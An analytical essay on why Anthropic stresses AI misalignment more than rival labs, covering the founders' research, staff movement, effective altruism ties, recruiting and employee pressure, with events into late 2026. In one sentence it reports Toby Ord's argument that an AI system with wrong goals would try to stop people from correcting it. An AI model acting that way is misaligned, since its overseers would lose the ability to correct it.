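After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Anthropic expressed "excitement" about a possible merger that could have put Amodei in charge of both companies, according to the deposition Drew describes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The talks ended almost at once. But if Amodei was willing to go back to OpenAI once Altman was gone, he probably objected more to its leadership than to its products, which by then included ChatGPT.

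The best documentary evidence for the safety account is a memo, described by Hagey, that Amodei wrote in his last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he contrasted "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of advanced AI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market. Amodei wrote the memo before Anthropic had anything to sell, though he was about to start a company and needed colleagues to join him.

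In these accounts, the two sides argued about governments, products, credit and one another, but they never fell out over misalignment in particular. The early papers therefore show better than the departure does that the founders brought a concern with misalignment to Anthropic. The departure mainly explains why they were free to build a company around that concern.

### Worried founders elsewhere

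Founders of OpenAI and DeepMind also worried about AI early. In June 2015, while he was helping to found OpenAI, Altman said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that some great companies would come first, according to Lovely's *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*. He had warned about superhuman machine intelligence a few months earlier. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered virus. When Zuckerberg was interested in buying DeepMind, its founders insisted that an independent ethics board oversee any general AI the company built. Zuckerberg balked, and they sold to Google instead.

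Musk is the hardest case for the idea that founders who worry about AI create companies that share the concern. He helped found OpenAI and warned publicly about AI for years, but xAI, which he founded later, has a poor reputation for safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that a former OpenAI employee who testified for Musk's side about OpenAI's failings conceded, as her "speculative opinion", that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that Musk presented himself in court in April 2026 as a leading advocate of AI safety, while OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had been fine with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. People argue over Amodei's departure in much the same terms.

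Early alarm therefore can't explain the gap on its own, but early research experience explains more of it. Altman and Musk had warned about the danger, whereas Amodei, Olah and Brown had spent years doing research on it. Someone who has done the research knows which experiments are worth running and whom to hire, and is less likely to move on to another subject when interest in it fades. That experience distinguishes Anthropic from OpenAI and xAI, but not from DeepMind, since Legg worked on the same 2017 paper.

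Legg, however, did not run DeepMind, which has belonged to Google since 2014. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and the founders together hold a majority of the ordinary stockholder votes. The combination of research experience and control may explain the difference. It fits all five companies, but so would many other combinations, and a critic could fairly say that control was added to the explanation only because research experience alone did not fit DeepMind.

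Amodei's worry also did not always make him want to speak in public. Hagey describes an argument in early 2016 at the San Francisco house Amodei shared with his sister and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy that promoted effective altruism. Brockman, who was visiting, said that if AI was going to change everyone's life, its makers should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky were reluctant to broadcast the most dramatic expectations, and Amodei thought it better to tell the government first. They were arguing about how fast AI might advance, which is not quite the same as misalignment. Still, Amodei's present habit of warning the public did not simply carry over from that time.

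### Do worried researchers end up at Anthropic?

The difference could also come from staff moving between companies, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 20 of whom are mainly worried about misalignment, and 10 of those 20 leave to start a rival. Everyone at the rival is then mainly worried about misalignment, while the share at the old company has fallen from 20% to about 11%.

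About a dozen people left OpenAI with the Amodeis, but OpenAI then rebuilt its alignment staff. In January 2021 it hired Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" while at DeepMind, to lead its work on alignment. Paul Christiano, the paper's first author, left OpenAI around the same time but founded a research nonprofit instead of joining Anthropic.

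In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team called Superalignment, led by Leike and Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team was supposed to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI was then arguably talking about misalignment as prominently as Anthropic, even though everyone who cared about it had supposedly left OpenAI two and a half years earlier.

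The Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. About two weeks later he joined Anthropic to continue the same research. His move is the best example of sorting, because he said he left OpenAI because it gave safety too little priority, and he then chose Anthropic.

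Schulman, who had worked with Amodei and Olah on *Concrete Problems*, left for Anthropic that August. He too said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, but he added that OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research and that he was not leaving for lack of support. He left Anthropic for another startup after only about six months. His case shows that Anthropic attracted people interested in alignment, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI drove them out.

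Sutskever founded his own company, Safe Superintelligence, rather than joining Anthropic, and testified that he had been "very unhappy" about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. In the other direction, OpenAI hired its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026, according to TechCrunch.

These few people are prominent, so they may not be typical. A proper test would track everyone who had published on misalignment at any of the five companies and compare how many moved to Anthropic with how many left it, adjusting for company size. It would also have to separate concern about misalignment from pay and other reasons researchers choose an employer.

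The gap between the two companies probably did widen for a while because people worried about misalignment moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Altman's optimistic essay of September 2024 came a few months after Leike left OpenAI. But OpenAI's renewed emphasis in 2026 followed an accident and happened without the people who had left coming back, so staffing clearly isn't the only thing that determines how much a company says about misalignment.

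Sorting is also more likely to enlarge a difference between companies than to start one. Leike could move to Anthropic for its alignment research only because Anthropic was already doing some. Sorting may explain why the emphasis lasted. Kahn noted that all seven founders were still at Anthropic in late 2025, and Daniela Amodei said this helped preserve the culture in different parts of the company. By then, Musk, Sutskever and Schulman had left OpenAI.

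### The founders and the race

Critics within the AI safety community believe Anthropic's founders did as much as anyone to start the AI race they now warn about.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase computing power, data or model size, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. It also found that the most efficient way to use a given amount of computing power was to train a very large model and stop well before it had learned all it could. A competitor could use these findings as a guide to building its own models. GPT-3 followed the same approach a few months later, at ten times the size of previous models of its type. Four of the paper's ten authors (Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Brown and Amodei) later co-founded Anthropic, and Kahn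 writes that Amodei "helped create this race".

Critics argue that if these researchers had been as worried about misalignment as they say, they would have slowed this work down or at least kept the results to themselves. One reply is that someone else would soon have done it anyway, but the critics doubt that. Google had invented the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on, but its executives were slow to invest heavily in large language models until ChatGPT forced them to.

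Another defense is that a careful group at the front can take time to make its models safe before releasing them. That didn't happen at OpenAI, which began offering commercial access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the research. Some defenders also argue that steady scaling is safer than holding back, because unused computing power would otherwise pile up and lead to a sudden jump later. Critics answer that anyone in a race could make the same argument.

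The founders could have been worried about AI even if they were wrong to scale up these models. A researcher can think that AI is dangerous but coming regardless, and then decide to help build it. The research on human feedback even gave them a reason to want better language models, since a model has to understand language fairly well before anyone can use language to teach it complicated human values. But the scaling work is evidence against the idea that fear of misalignment outweighed their other aims. They wanted to build powerful AI as well as make it safe, as Amodei indicated when he described the group's two beliefs.

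The scaling results may even have made the founders more worried. Someone who had seen a trend hold across seven orders of magnitude could naturally expect much more capable systems within years instead of decades, and problems that sounded speculative in 2016 would then seem urgent. That could help explain why misalignment became central to a company founded in 2021, although the researchers who stayed at OpenAI had seen the same results.

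## How much of the emphasis comes from effective altruism?

Several of Anthropic's founders had spent years around effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. If they learned from EA to rank misaligned AI above most other problems, that could explain why they worried more about the scaling results than other people at OpenAI did.

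### Why EA took up AI

Effective altruism started with the question of which charities do the most good per dollar. Its members usually compare problems by how much harm they do, how far extra work would reduce that harm, and how few people are already working on them. Malaria scores well on the first two criteria, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year and bed nets are cheap. Hardly anyone was working on misaligned AI when the movement began, so it scored well on the third.

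It also scores well on the first if it could cause extinction. About 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. If a trillion more people would be born if humanity survives, the same reduction is worth about a million lives. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) explains that AI safety is a particular focus of EA's "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority.

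That arithmetic applies equally to asteroids, but EA thinkers rank AI higher because they consider an AI catastrophe much more likely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the EA charity Giving What We Can, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord reasoned that humans control their future because of their mental abilities, and could lose that control to systems with greater abilities. A system with the wrong goals would also have a reason to stop people from correcting it, whereas even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors who could rebuild.

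Ord acknowledged that these numbers are guesses. Critics object that multiplying a guess by a trillion future people can justify almost anything, but if the risk is 1 in 10, or even 1 in 100, the argument works without counting future people.

A company run by people who accepted this reasoning would probably talk more about permanent disasters than about biased chatbots. It would put misalignment first and engineered diseases second, argue from the size of the stakes while admitting the odds were unclear, and favor research its rivals neglected. Anthropic fits this description well in its 2023 essay and its early focus on interpretability.

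The founders' earlier research could also explain all of that. EA better explains some of Anthropic's odder interests. For example, the company has hired a researcher to study whether AI models have welfare that matters morally. Working on reward hacking wouldn't lead anyone to that question, but people in EA took it seriously long before most of the industry did.

### Money, staff and trustees

Investors linked to effective altruism supplied much of Anthropic's early capital. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded work on AI risk for years, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese commentary that treats effective altruism as a cult, gives the same amount. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, also invested early and sat in on board meetings without a vote.

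In April 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then the best-known donor in effective altruism, invested about $500 million in Anthropic. That was around 70% of what the company had raised by then. FTX collapsed that November, a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024. The shares carried no votes, so even Anthropic's largest investor at the time had little formal power over what the company said.

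The founders' personal ties to effective altruism predate the company. Dario Amodei became interested in GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good they do, in about 2008, when he was a doctoral student in physics. In a 2010 guest post on GiveWell's blog, he described deciding whether to give $10,000 to a group fighting tuberculosis in adults or one vaccinating African children, according to *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026). Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, recalled a car ride when both were doctoral students in which he and Amodei discussed which charitable causes could do the most good. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes this as the conversation that first bonded them.

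Holden Karnofsky is the most direct link between the movement and the company. He co-founded GiveWell and then ran Open Philanthropy, the foundation that distributes much of Moskovitz's money. He shared a house with Dario Amodei, took him on as a scientific adviser, and married Daniela Amodei in 2017. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help with its safety strategy. His friendship with the founders might have started the company's emphasis on misalignment, but his hiring can't have, because the company had already been emphasizing it for years.

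The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, began with several trustees who had ties to effective altruism. Zach Robinson runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah had been a managing director at GiveWell, and Paul Christiano had advised Open Philanthropy. Kanika Bahl's charity, Evidence Action, had received grants on GiveWell's recommendation, though that alone doesn't make her an effective altruist.

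Most of them have since left. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, was joining the trust. Robinson and Bahl left in January 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and government, joined. The economist Ben Bernanke joined in July, and the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). After these changes, Shah was the only trustee with a background in an EA organization. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust now looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

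### What Anthropic's leaders say about EA

In a 2023 podcast, Dario Amodei said he didn't consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it." Daniela Amodei went further, telling Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on EA, didn't identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was a bit outdated. But Shultz points out that the website for her wedding to Karnofsky described them both as "excited about effective altruism". Amanda Askell, an early employee who helps write the document that sets out Claude's values, told Wired that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that EA was "not a theme of the organization".

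Some people in EA found these answers evasive, including at least one Anthropic employee who said that many colleagues identified with the movement. EA has no formal membership, so the Amodeis can truthfully say they don't belong to it even if it influenced them. Their records from before FTX collapsed are better evidence of whether it did than what they told reporters afterward, because Bankman-Fried's fraud had given any company a good reason to distance itself from EA.

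In 2026 Anthropic also gained a political reason. That September the US Department of Defense posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described EA-linked groups as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", Scribner reported. A memo blaming the movement for building an "AI-doom pipeline" then circulated in the White House. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo named both Amodeis among the people who built the EA network and called their family ties to it "The Anthropic knot".

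The ties described in the memo do exist. Its author, a political adviser to Trump, also listed causes such as veganism and rights for digital minds, without linking them directly to Amodei. The memo was meant to make the movement look strange, but seeming strange has no bearing on whether its members are right about AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that critics of the campaign said its purpose was to distract from growing public concern about AI risk.

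The label also suggests more agreement than there is. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) writes that many people in EA, even some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill everyone. Robinson told the news agency AFP that global health and development had for many years received much more of the movement's money than AI had (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, eNCA, 2026). The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, answered the Department of Defense by pointing to the movement's record on global poverty. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), he cites GiveWell's estimate that the $1.4 billion it has directed to charities will save over 340,000 lives. So a person's ties to EA are not enough to predict that they will put misalignment first.

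### Which came first?

Amodei was interested in EA years before his first paper on AI accidents, but in 2008 GiveWell focused on global health. As far as the record shows, he was choosing between tuberculosis and vaccine charities at the time. EA's big donors turned to AI later. Huxiu dates Open Philanthropy's report on AI risk to 2015, the year before Amodei and Chris Olah published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

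The two are only a year apart, so it is hard to say who influenced whom. Amodei was one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers, so he may have influenced effective altruists' views on AI as much as they influenced his. Other Anthropic founders were reportedly also very interested in EA when they lived in the same San Francisco house. A group of friends seem to have formed their views on AI and charity together, and some went on to run Open Philanthropy while others started Anthropic.

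People outside the movement, such as Legg and Altman, reached the same conclusion on their own, so EA wasn't necessary for the concern. But it may have influenced what people did about it. Someone worried about AI can also be worried about many other problems, and EA's practice of ranking causes pushes people to pick one and work on it.

Changes in ownership provide a rough test of whether early EA investors were the reason Anthropic talked about misalignment. Those investors led the funding in 2021 and 2022, but the initial public offering alone raised more than $80 billion, over a hundred times as much as those two rounds. If they had been the reason, Anthropic should have talked about misalignment less as their share shrank, but the Hacker-Opus research and Amodei's renewed calls for alignment work both came in 2026.

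The S-1 that Anthropic wrote for its new shareholders suggests the opposite. Mowshowitz complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and mostly treated alignment as an ordinary problem, so that the company would sound as normal as possible. But a prospectus would probably be restrained about extinction whoever owned the shares, and there is no Anthropic prospectus from 2021 to compare it with.

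The test also leaves out the founders, who still control a majority of the ordinary stockholder votes, however much stock Amazon and Google own. If EA influenced Anthropic through the founders' convictions, selling shares to others would have little effect on that influence.

### EA at the other companies

OpenAI also had strong ties to EA. In 2017 Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to it, and Karnofsky, a leading figure in EA, joined its board as part of the arrangement. Moskovitz, who funded the grant, later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business. At first glance this counts against the EA explanation, since OpenAI later emphasized misalignment less than Anthropic did despite these ties.

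However, OpenAI's ties to effective altruism were partly through people who later founded Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, advised the foundation, and lived with Karnofsky, who ran it. The Amodeis left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and Karnofsky left its board in 2021. OpenAI had then lost its closest EA connections and Anthropic had gained them, so comparing the two companies after that partly means comparing one with those connections to one without them.

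OpenAI's board still had two directors with links to effective altruism (EA), Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In November 2023 they voted with Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo to dismiss Altman. Many people in Silicon Valley took this for an EA coup. The board said it dismissed Altman because he hadn't been consistently candid with it, and Sutskever's memo accusing him of lying supports that account. Altman returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

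Six months later OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, and that September Altman published the essay that mentioned only jobs as a risk. This sequence would be expected if EA-linked directors had been helping to keep misalignment on the agenda, but also if the failed dismissal had simply strengthened Altman and discouraged the safety researchers. OpenAI took up misalignment again in 2026 after an accident, without any return of EA directors, so a company evidently doesn't need the movement to talk about the subject.

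Google DeepMind had a smaller tie to EA. Tallinn was an early investor there too, but Google bought the company in 2014, which ended any influence he had as a shareholder. Some safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI have links to EA, but they don't run either company.

Musk, who owns xAI, recommended *What We Owe the Future*, a book on longtermism by the EA philosopher William MacAskill, in 2022, calling it "a close match for my philosophy". But xAI has a poor reputation for safety. Meta has the weakest connection to EA, since Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook but left in 2008, long before it trained any frontier model.

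Across the five companies, donations and agreement with EA's ideas are poor predictors of how much a company emphasizes misalignment. Anthropic differs in that people who had absorbed those ideas early founded the company, ran it, and hired others who shared them. EA's influence is hard to separate from that of the founders' research, because the same people brought both. EA may explain why they prioritized misalignment, while their research made them able to work on it.

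### The quarrel inside the movement

People in EA disagree about whether Anthropic has advanced the movement's aims or exploited them. Its supporters argue that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should help build it. They add that some safety methods can only be tested on the most capable models, and that if everyone worried about the risk refused to work at frontier companies, those companies would carry on with fewer cautious staff. On this view, Anthropic's warnings are the result EA should have hoped its money would produce.

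The critics think that Anthropic used EA's language to gain the trust of donors and recruits and then joined the race. Their main example is a disputed promise. Several people who spoke with Amodei in the company's early years, including Moskovitz, came away believing that Anthropic would keep up with the most capable models but not release anything more capable. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as better than its rivals' models. Some employees have said that the policy was a priority at the time but never a commitment. No public document shows what Amodei said, but if an investor as close to the company as Moskovitz misunderstood the policy, Anthropic's leaders had at least not been clear.

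Moskovitz now criticizes the company openly. In a New York Times report reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), he said that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The couple moved their stake, worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it.

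Money can bias the movement's judgment of Anthropic more generally. Williams (2026) argues that EA is too tied to the AI industry to stop it, and too willing to let AI take charge of the future. Anthropic was worth a record $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading, and Pollard describes nonprofits preparing for donations from its newly rich employees. A charity that hopes for some of that money has a reason to go easy on the company. A group that attacks OpenAI's safety record may also be suspected of helping a company in which its donors own shares.

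Both camps want Anthropic to emphasize misalignment, but they disagree about whether it should build frontier models at all. Someone who accepts EA's argument and puts the risk at 1 in 10 could conclude either that careful people should build the technology first or that nobody should build it yet. Anthropic also had a practical reason to keep talking about misalignment in its early years, whatever its founders believed. Much of its money and many of its likely recruits came from the EA movement, whose members would have noticed if it stopped.

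## Does the emphasis help Anthropic hire and keep researchers?

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and AI companies compete to hire them. A researcher offered $3 million a year by a rival and $2 million by Anthropic would still choose Anthropic if working for a company that takes misalignment seriously were worth more to her than the extra $1 million. Rivals would also find it harder to hire her away later. With 200 such researchers, Anthropic would save $200 million a year, far more than it costs to write about risk.

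Staff like this also limit what the company can do. People who gave up money because of a promise have a reason to check whether the company is keeping that promise, and they can argue with executives, talk to reporters or quit if it isn't. A company that hired enough of them might struggle to stop talking about misalignment even if its leaders lost interest.

### Who joins and who stays

Anthropic attracts and keeps researchers unusually well. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British data company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. By Zeki's count, Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Google DeepMind's figure was about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from about 12 in the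 spring of 2023. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Fast growth raises a company's ratio of hires to departures, even if people leave at the usual rate. Zeki's growth figures allow a rough correction. Research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If Anthropic started with 100 researchers and grew to 252 while hiring 22 for each departure, it would hire about 159 and lose about 7. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures. On these assumptions, OpenAI lost staff at roughly three times Anthropic's rate, so growth explains only a small part of the difference. But the growth rates may not fit 2025 exactly. Most of Anthropic's researchers at the end of such a year would also be new, and new employees have a reason to stay until some of their shares vest.

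Anthropic barely leads DeepMind in older data. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, used LinkedIn profiles to work out what share of employees were still at each company two years after joining. The figure was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, where it covered the whole company and not just AI staff. xAI was too new to include. A two-point gap means very little in data from profiles that people write themselves, and DeepMind kept 78% of its employees without Anthropic's reputation for warning about misalignment.

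SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. The firm expected some imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable new startup and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff. It attributed Anthropic's success to the freedom researchers had there, the company's lack of emphasis on job titles, and Claude's popularity with programmers, but did not list safety as a reason.

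### Pay, shares and interesting work

In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg personally made enormous offers to recruit researchers to Meta from several companies, including Anthropic. OODA Loop reported that Amodei refused to match them, saying this would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached, and that he said employees were staying anyway.

If Anthropic employees turned down much more money from Meta, they must have valued something else at Anthropic very highly. But this is the account of Anthropic's chief executive, and some employees may have expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more than Meta's offer. That would have been a good bet, given the company's value when it went public. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of Meta's prized recruits soon left despite the high pay, some of them for OpenAI.

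Nolan interviewed five current and former DeepMind employees about why their colleagues were leaving. The interviewees mentioned reasons unrelated to misalignment, including cash from Meta and Microsoft, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers also disliked having to work on products, and DeepMind had made it harder to publish.

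Shares can't fully explain why Anthropic keeps its staff, because OpenAI's staff had them too and left much faster. Anthropic became more valuable than OpenAI only in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, but an employee choosing between them in 2025 might have preferred the smaller company because it had more room to grow. Retention will be better evidence of why people stay once Anthropic's staff can freely sell their shares, because anyone who stayed mainly for the money will then have less reason to stay.

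Some of Anthropic's best-known recruits had made their names in other fields. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, joined in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. DeepMind had moved most of the original AlphaFold team to other projects over the preceding year, so they had reasons to leave unrelated to Anthropic's warnings. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power and having a say in what their company built.

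Leike and Schulman said they joined Anthropic to work on alignment, but they were already alignment researchers. The emphasis on misalignment probably matters most to people like them. For everyone else, "the mission" may mean something broader. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and a biologist could join for that reason while thinking mainly about curing diseases.

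Amodei seems unsure why people join Anthropic. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about recruits who wanted the money rather than the mission. He would have reason to worry about this whether or not he was sincere about the mission, because people who join for money will leave for higher pay.

### A recruiting pitch or a shared belief?

In 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, accused Anthropic of using the language of safety to hire people. He argued that OpenAI had once attracted talented staff by being a nonprofit, and that Anthropic was now doing so with language that appeals to effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community with a long interest in AI risk. He doubted that the company as an institution cared about safety. He also believed that dozens of people working to make Anthropic's models more capable would have refused to do the same work at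 OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

If Samin is right about those dozens, the message helps Anthropic hire. That doesn't show that anyone designed it for recruiting, since a sincere message would appeal to the same people.

One commenter replied that Anthropic's leaders had no reason to fake their concern, because an extra dollar would be worthless to them if misaligned AI killed them. But this argument works only if they believe misaligned AI might kill them, which Samin's charge puts in doubt. The commenter also made the common defense that the race would go on without Anthropic, but Samin could accept that and still think the company chooses its words to attract staff.

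Samin says management talks about misalignment in order to hire. Management might instead talk about it because the staff already believe misalignment is a serious risk and would object if their leaders stopped. If the message is a recruiting pitch, executives should sound most alarmed where applicants can hear them and talk mainly about products and rivals in private. If management is voicing what its staff believe, people at the company should sound at least as worried in private as in public, and perhaps more so.

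Most of the public evidence fits shared belief better. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had worked for about four months on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were gambling with people's lives. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he also said executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. Since he had worked at both companies, he may not have meant Anthropic's executives specifically.

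Some of Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In an internal chat that The New York Times saw, one employee wrote that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying (Egypt Independent, *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety*, 2026). Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

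*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar admission in the S-1, where the company told investors that concern about catastrophic or existential risk exists even "within our organization". It isn't clear from the phrase whether the worried people are managers.

Worried employees are weaker evidence than they seem that Anthropic's leaders are worried, because a company that had recruited with this message for five years would have many such employees by now, whatever its leaders thought. Executives' private remarks are more informative, but a cynical executive would have to sound worried in front of staff too, since any of them might talk to a reporter. The most revealing conversations would be ones that neither staff nor applicants could hear. Samin claimed to know about some, and said that Anthropic's people sounded much like OpenAI's lobbyists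 when they discussed existential risk with government officials. He would not describe one meeting in detail because that would expose his source, so outsiders can't check his account of it.

Coxon's testimony is some evidence that the pitch isn't empty. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to do so. He had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had no stake in protecting the company. If he had found that its leaders didn't mean what they said, his resignation would have been the natural time to say so. However, he had only four months to find out, and he still owned equity in OpenAI.

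### Pressure from staff

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The tools would make it possible to slow development if necessary. A copy of the signatory list from the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

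Anthropic's lead is larger as a share of staff, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all have more employees. Guo, Ao and colleagues put Anthropic's headcount at 4,155 in February 2026, which would mean about 13% of its staff signed, or somewhat less if the company had grown by July. But the letter is about the speed of AI development, and someone could support it because of job losses or cyberattacks without thinking much about misalignment.

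The letter is also poor evidence that staff were pushing their employers. Amodei signed it, along with at least four of his co-founders. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording. Employees risk little by signing a letter that their chief executive has signed. But 267 people signed anonymously, including some at Anthropic, so perhaps not everyone felt safe.

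Coxon had signed too, and his resignation six weeks later put more pressure on the companies than his signature had. His post had 169 million views within five days. On September 12, four days after the post appeared, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The timing suggests the resignation had some effect, but Amodei had already supported a slowdown in July, and the Hugging Face break-in had given every company another reason to reconsider.

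Staff at other companies also pressure their executives. About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google told The New York Times about organizing through encrypted chats and private dinners, and some AI workers urged their executives to pause development. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) carried a report that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives and shaping policy at OpenAI and elsewhere. Companies need these researchers to build better models, so any deal to slow down would have to satisfy the researchers too.

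Most employees have much less bargaining power. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers did not raise their safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. If Anthropic's staff speak more freely, as their internal chat suggests, a similar level of worry could have more effect there than at its rivals.

At its public offering, Anthropic also authorized a class of stock that gives employees other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters, but no money. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The employees can't do this without the founders, so their votes give them more influence when they agree with management than when they want to force it to change.

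Pressure from staff can't have started Anthropic's emphasis, because the founders were writing about misalignment before they had any employees. Staff pressure may have changed OpenAI more. Its chief executive had mostly stopped talking about the danger by 2024, and its researchers were among the most outspoken in 2026.

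## Do business customers reward the emphasis?

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and a business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts or code needs to trust it. Perhaps Anthropic talks about misalignment because doing so reassures these customers. A company that makes its money from advertising would have less reason to discuss it.

Anthropic's leaders say that safety helps sales. Dario Amodei told Kahn in 2025 that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that businesses want, because "businesses value trust and reliability". Daniela Amodei has argued that no one asks for a less safe product. In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" attracts enterprises. But these statements all use "safety" broadly, and a customer could agree with them all while thinking only about leaked data, not misalignment.

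### Who pays each company

More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, and together they provided 74% of its revenue, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors. Nearly all of these customers are presumably businesses, as are some of the smaller ones, so the share of revenue from businesses is probably higher than 74%. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* puts it at 80%, and inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* at about 85%. But EMARKETER expected only 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Gemini.

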